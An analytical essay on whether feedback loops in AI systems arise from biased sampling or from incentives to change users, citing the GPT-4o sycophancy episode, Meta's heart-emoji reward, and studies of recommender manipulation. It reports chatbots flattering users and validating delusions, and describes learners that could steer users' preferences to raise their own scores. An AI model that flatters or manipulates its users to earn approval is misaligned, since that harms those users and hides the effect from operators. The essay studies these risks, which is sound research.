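This was a failure of training on approval. The model pleased its users, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it changed them in ways that earned better ratings later. A myopic learner could have developed the same behaviour, because an agreeable answer can earn a thumbs-up straight away.

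The planned correction may matter more for ADS than the original mistake did. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of or regret, but it would also make training select for effects over a longer period, which Krueger and colleagues' argument requires.

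Some selection of this kind may already have happened. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes a version of the update, labelled "HH" internally, that won A/B tests because users returned more often. Whether users return depends on their earlier conversations, so such a test rewards effects that last beyond a single answer. But people return to a product because they find it useful as well as because they have become dependent on it, and a return rate does not distinguish between the two.

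*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already lonely or unwell may also have used it more.

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of a chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji from users, then used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the emoji reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight by 28%.

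The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on the reward, the chatbot also began ending its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use the heart to close a friendly conversation. Here too the chatbot pleased its users, or at least prompted them to press the button. Han and colleagues did not measure whether users' interests or beliefs had changed. But they chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, so the reward was an indirect measure of later behaviour.

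Conversations that may do lasting harm can be rated more highly than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of positive ratings than average. Where harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings were above average if users' beliefs had been distorted, but well below average if their value judgements or actions had been. A company that trained on these ratings could therefore reward the distortion of beliefs and discourage the distortion of value judgements and actions. The study could not compare each conversation with a less harmful version, so it does not show that the disempowering parts earned the good ratings.

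No published field study appears to have shown that a deployed system learned to change its users because the change improved its later performance. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. The chatbot cases since then show that companies train on users' approval and choose between versions partly by whether people come back, but not that either process has produced auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) as a strategy.

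A company could test for it by training two versions of a recommender on the same long-term measure of engagement. One would serve the same people for months. The other would serve a new random group every week, so any change it made in people could not raise its later engagement. If only the first version learned to shift people's interests, the likely reason would be that the shift increased its measured engagement. But the experiment would work only by letting a recommender manipulate real people, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cited the ethical problems of experimenting on users as a reason to improve the simulations instead.

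## Sampling error or incentive: the two accounts compared

If a recommender's users watch a narrower range of videos every month, its developers may have misread data that the recommender helped produce. They may instead have selected a version that scores well because its users have become easier to predict. Researchers in fairness and statistics worry mainly about misread data. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, worry more about learners that score better by changing their data. Fixing one problem can leave the other untouched or make it worse.

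### The case for each account

The sampling account assumes very little about the learner. Engineers train it on records that its earlier decisions helped to select, and they treat those records as a fair sample. In the urn model, a learner that only tallies past crimes can end up sending every patrol to one district. Decisions can also change the people a model scores, as when a default lowers a borrower's credit score. Researchers can often check this account against outside evidence, such as loans approved at random or a survey of crime victims.

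The incentive account holds that a learner can score better on its own objective because the data changed, even if its estimates are all accurate and nobody intended this. Krueger and colleagues argue that an ordinary change to the training process can be enough to make a learner start exploiting such gains. The account's main strength is that it explains why better engineering might not help. Sampling errors should shrink as engineers collect more representative data, but a more capable learner may be better at finding ways to change its users that raise its score.

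Some researchers draw on both literatures. Krueger and colleagues cite the pneumonia model that underestimated the danger to asthma patients, along with work by Schulam and Saria on keeping medical predictions accurate when doctors act on them, but they describe their aim as managing incentives, not accuracy. Carroll and colleagues cite Krueger's argument about incentives. They also cite three simulation studies from the recommender literature as evidence that myopic systems can shift users in undesirable ways. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) separates research on errors in the recommender (bias) from research on changes in its users (influence).

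### Three tests

Three questions help to tell the accounts apart:

1. Does correcting for how the system collected its data remove the drift?
2. Does the drift remain when the learner optimises only its immediate loss?
3. Does stronger optimisation, meaning a longer planning horizon or harder selection on later results, increase the drift?

The answers below come from models and simulations, since no field study has run all three tests.

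| Case | Does correcting the data remove the drift? | Does it remain with immediate loss only? | Does stronger optimisation increase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols that learn from discovered crime | Yes, if every district has some chance of a patrol | Yes | Only if the goal is to predict or find recorded crime |
| Loans with missing repayment data | Yes, if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval | Yes | Probably not, because planning ahead favours exploration |
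| Departing users | Yes, if the operator still gives weight to those who left | Yes | Yes, in one simulation that rewarded average accuracy |
| Recommender whose users have fixed tastes | Partly, in a preliminary simulation | Yes | Not tested |
| Recommender that changes its users' tastes | No | Yes, but less of it | Yes, in simulations |

The drift remains under immediate loss in every row, so none of these loops needs an incentive to start. The size of the remaining drift is more informative than its presence. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender shifted users less than the long-term one did, so planning ahead increased a drift that also occurred without it.

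The earlier lending example shows why the third question is useful. A lender that underrated a group expected to lose about $5,000 on 200 trial loans, but those loans could have revealed that lending to the whole group would earn $250,000. A lender that counts only today's profit will refuse the trial loans, while one that also counts later profit has a reason to make them. A longer horizon therefore tends to correct the lender's error. If a recommender can change users' tastes, however, a longer horizon gives it more time to profit from the change.

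### Changing the records or changing the people

The urn runs away although it has no objective over future data, or even a loss to minimise, and weighting the discoveries cures it.

However, the same model can also contain an incentive. Suppose the police judge their software by the share of recorded crimes in the district it ranked first. On average, 100 patrols split evenly discover 5 crimes in district A and 5.5 in district B, so software that ranks B first scores 52%. If every patrol goes to B, the software scores 100%. Nothing in the urn model selects for this score, so the incentive stays hidden and the runaway happens without it. If a developer selected for the score, the software might learn to cause the runaway.

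Weighting would remove this incentive too. In the earlier weighting example, the counts were 11 for B and 10 for A, so B's share is again 52%. As long as A keeps some chance of a patrol, sending more patrols to B no longer raises the expected score, because patrols in the model change the records but not the crime rates.

Unlike sampling error, a recommender's effect on its users would remain even with perfect data. In the earlier example, a month of mostly sport raised a reader's clicks on sport from 60% to 90%, and the recommender's accuracy rose too. A correctly weighted score would also rise, because the reader really has become more predictable.

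Better data could even make the problem worse. Steering a reader requires data on how she would respond to articles the learner seldom shows her, and exploration provides that data. A myopic learner would use it to choose better articles for her now, while one that plans ahead could also use it to change what she wants.

### When the dissatisfied users leave

The departure of users is harder to classify as sampling error or incentive. More data per round would not prevent the drift that Hashimoto and colleagues described, because a small imbalance can grow even if every round of training finds the model with the lowest true average loss for its current users. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) point out in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that overall accuracy can improve as the badly served minority shrinks, although the training need not aim to shrink it.

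Whether the data are biased also depends on whom the operator thinks the service should serve, since the records may be a perfect sample of the people who still use it. In the earlier example of a speech recogniser with 100 users, retraining favoured a new version once ten of the 20 badly served users had left. If the operator counts each of the remaining ten twice, to stand in for those who left, the old version again has the lower error rate, at 14% compared with 14.2%.

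This correction requires the operator to know which group each user belongs to, and at least some minority users must remain. Hashimoto and colleagues' worst-case training does not need group labels. But both remedies depend on a judgement that the missing users still matter, and the operator cannot get that judgement from the data.

The operator may also have an incentive to lose the minority, depending on how it scores the service. If all 20 badly served users leave, the new version's average error is 9.5%, compared with 14% for the old version with all users present. An operator who compares only these averages will prefer the version that drove people away. But if each user makes one request, the old version handles 86 requests correctly and the new one about 72. A company that counts satisfied users has little reason to lose the minority unless serving it is expensive.

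An operator could test for the incentive by keeping the training method fixed and changing only how it picks the winning version. In one arm, it would compare average errors among the users who remain after three months. In the other, it would count everyone present at the start and treat departures as failures. If the first arm lost more of the minority, selection would be adding to the drift. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, the mix of users changed faster when an outer process copied the most accurate recommenders, which suggests that selection does add to the drift.

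### Learning and steering

Performative prediction, the theory of models that change the data they predict, connects the two accounts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split a model's performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets is the candidate's loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss that occurs because deploying the candidate changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this term "steering".

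Suppose an operator has two candidate models for the reader of sport and politics. One predicts her clicks from the time of day and does not change her habits. The other always shows her sport and predicts that she will click on it.

| Candidate | Error on current data | Change caused by deployment | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the time of day | 30% | None | 30% |
| Always sport | 40% | −30 points | 10% |

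Retraining on current data selects the time-of-day model. Deploying it does not change the data, so further retraining would select it again, which makes it performatively stable. The sport model is performatively optimal because it has the lowest error once its effect on the reader is included.

A stable model can still have changed people, but its training did not account for that influence. An optimal model uses its influence wherever doing so lowers its loss. The sampling account therefore describes problems that can arise when training does not account for a model's influence, while the incentive account describes those that can arise when training rewards it.

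However, the theory does not distinguish between changes in the records, in the people and in who remains, since D(θ) can stand for any of them. In the urn model, software that sends every patrol to B and predicts that every recorded crime will come from B is never wrong. It is performatively optimal for predicting records but useless for comparing crime rates.

To find an optimal model, a firm has to learn how people would respond to models it hasn't yet deployed. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, mention randomised experiments, A/B tests and explicit models of the response as ways to learn this. Fairness researchers would consider A/B tests a sensible way to check a model's effects. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the same concern as Krueger and colleagues, that repeated training, retraining and tuning might also push recommenders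 towards long-term manipulation.

### How far a firm could steer

Performative power measures how much a firm could change a population by changing its algorithm. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f, dist is a chosen measure of the difference, and E denotes an expected value. Suppose a video platform has only two possible changes to its ranking. One would change the time each viewer spends on political videos by an average of 10 minutes a week, and the other by 25. The platform's power over political viewing is then 25 minutes a week. Increases and decreases both count, so they do not cancel out.

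The definition leads to a limit on what steering can gain. If a firm trains a model on data from any earlier deployment, then

loss of that model ≤ loss of the optimal model + 4 × L × P,

where both losses are measured after deployment and L is the most that the loss can change when a person's data moves by one unit. If L is 0.5 and P is 0.02, perfect steering could lower the loss by at most 0.04. For this bound, P has to cover every model the firm could deploy and all the data that enters the loss. A firm with no performative power has nothing to gain from steering. A firm with a lot of power may still gain little, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

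Competition affects this power. Hardt and colleagues modelled people who change their features to get a favourable decision when the benefit makes the change worthwhile, such as video makers who adapt to a ranking. A monopoly had the most power if it could personalise its decisions, while two firms that offered perfect substitutes had none at equilibrium. In another model, firms shared a population evenly. As their number grew, the market approached a performatively stable model, but if the firms colluded, they would all choose the performatively optimal one. The incentive to steer can thus depend on the market as well as the training method, and experiments on a single learner cannot show the market's effect.

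Outsiders can estimate a lower limit on performative power without knowing what the firm's algorithm optimises. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments in which consistently moving Google's top search result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They then imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. Assuming a slightly weaker effect in second place, they multiply 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 and conclude that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. The effect of position comes from an experiment, but the other numbers are mostly illustrative.

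A firm's power over today's clicks may be a poor guide to its power over users' interests next month. The YouTube experiment described earlier changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. To assess the incentive account, researchers would need to measure the firm's power over whatever determines its later score, which takes longer than swapping two search results. Even then, they would learn how much the firm could steer users, but not whether its system had learned to do so.

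### Harms, evidence and remedies

On the sampling account, the harm falls mainly on identifiable groups, such as residents of an over-patrolled district or applicants whom a lender wrongly rejects. The operator often loses too. A lender misses profitable customers and a police department misjudges where crime is, so both have some reason to correct the error. On the incentive account, the harm can fall on any user, including those in the majority, and the operator's own measure improves, so the problem is harder to notice and the operator has less reason to fix it.

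The two accounts require different evidence. To show a sampling error, researchers can compare a model's estimates with a source that its decisions did not affect. To show that training favoured influence over users, they have to compare learners that had the same opportunities to change people but different rewards for doing so. Observing one recommender is not enough, because it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes this difficulty. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that even if users clearly changed, deciding whether the change was harmful involves a dispute about values.

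The remedies can conflict. Weighting and exploration correct a narrow sample, while short horizons, context swapping and penalties for shifting users are meant to hide or remove an incentive. A strictly myopic learner gains nothing from exploring, because the benefits come only later. Engineers can avoid this conflict by making a fixed share of decisions random instead of leaving exploration to the learner. Context swapping would not correct the sampling error in the urn model. If police departments rotated their software between cities, each city's records would still come from the places where its own patrols had been.

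Some fairness researchers propose steering as a remedy. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in each of two groups. If 80% of the first group would repay and 50% of the second, then 94% of approved applicants repay in the first group, compared with 80% in the second. Equal error rates therefore come with unequal repayment among approved applicants, unless the groups' underlying repayment rates are equal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses proposals to use a model's influence on people to bring such underlying rates together. It warns that these proposals rely on treating groups differently and that using incentives to achieve fairness involves moral trade-offs.

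A similar disagreement exists about performativity in general. Fybish and Susnjak describe the philosopher Khosrowi's distinction between an appraisal view, which sees a model's influence as potentially good, and a mitigation view, which tries to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because designers who welcome influence may let their values undermine a model's credibility, while those who always suppress it may give up benefits, such as a hospital preventing the readmissions that its model predicts.

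### What each side can say against the other

A defender of the sampling account can object that the evidence for learned steering comes mostly from simulations whose designers built in a reward for it. Learned steering is not needed to explain why borrowers are wrongly rejected or districts are over-patrolled, and a shorter planning horizon would not have prevented either problem.

Alignment researchers can reply that the lack of field evidence proves little, because training on immediate loss tends to hide the incentive and few researchers have designed studies of deployed systems to detect it. They also object that better estimates, which are the cure under the sampling account, could help a system that plans ahead steer people more effectively. This objection is stronger for platforms that train on long-term engagement than for a lender that retrains a simple credit model every few months.

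An operator can partly separate the two effects by testing each new version on people it has not yet influenced. In the reader example, the sport model has an error of 10% on readers it has already changed but 40% on similar readers who are new to it. The time-of-day model has an error of 30% on both groups, so it is more accurate on new readers, which is the fairer comparison. The test requires new users who resemble the existing ones, and a platform that already serves most of a country may not have many left.
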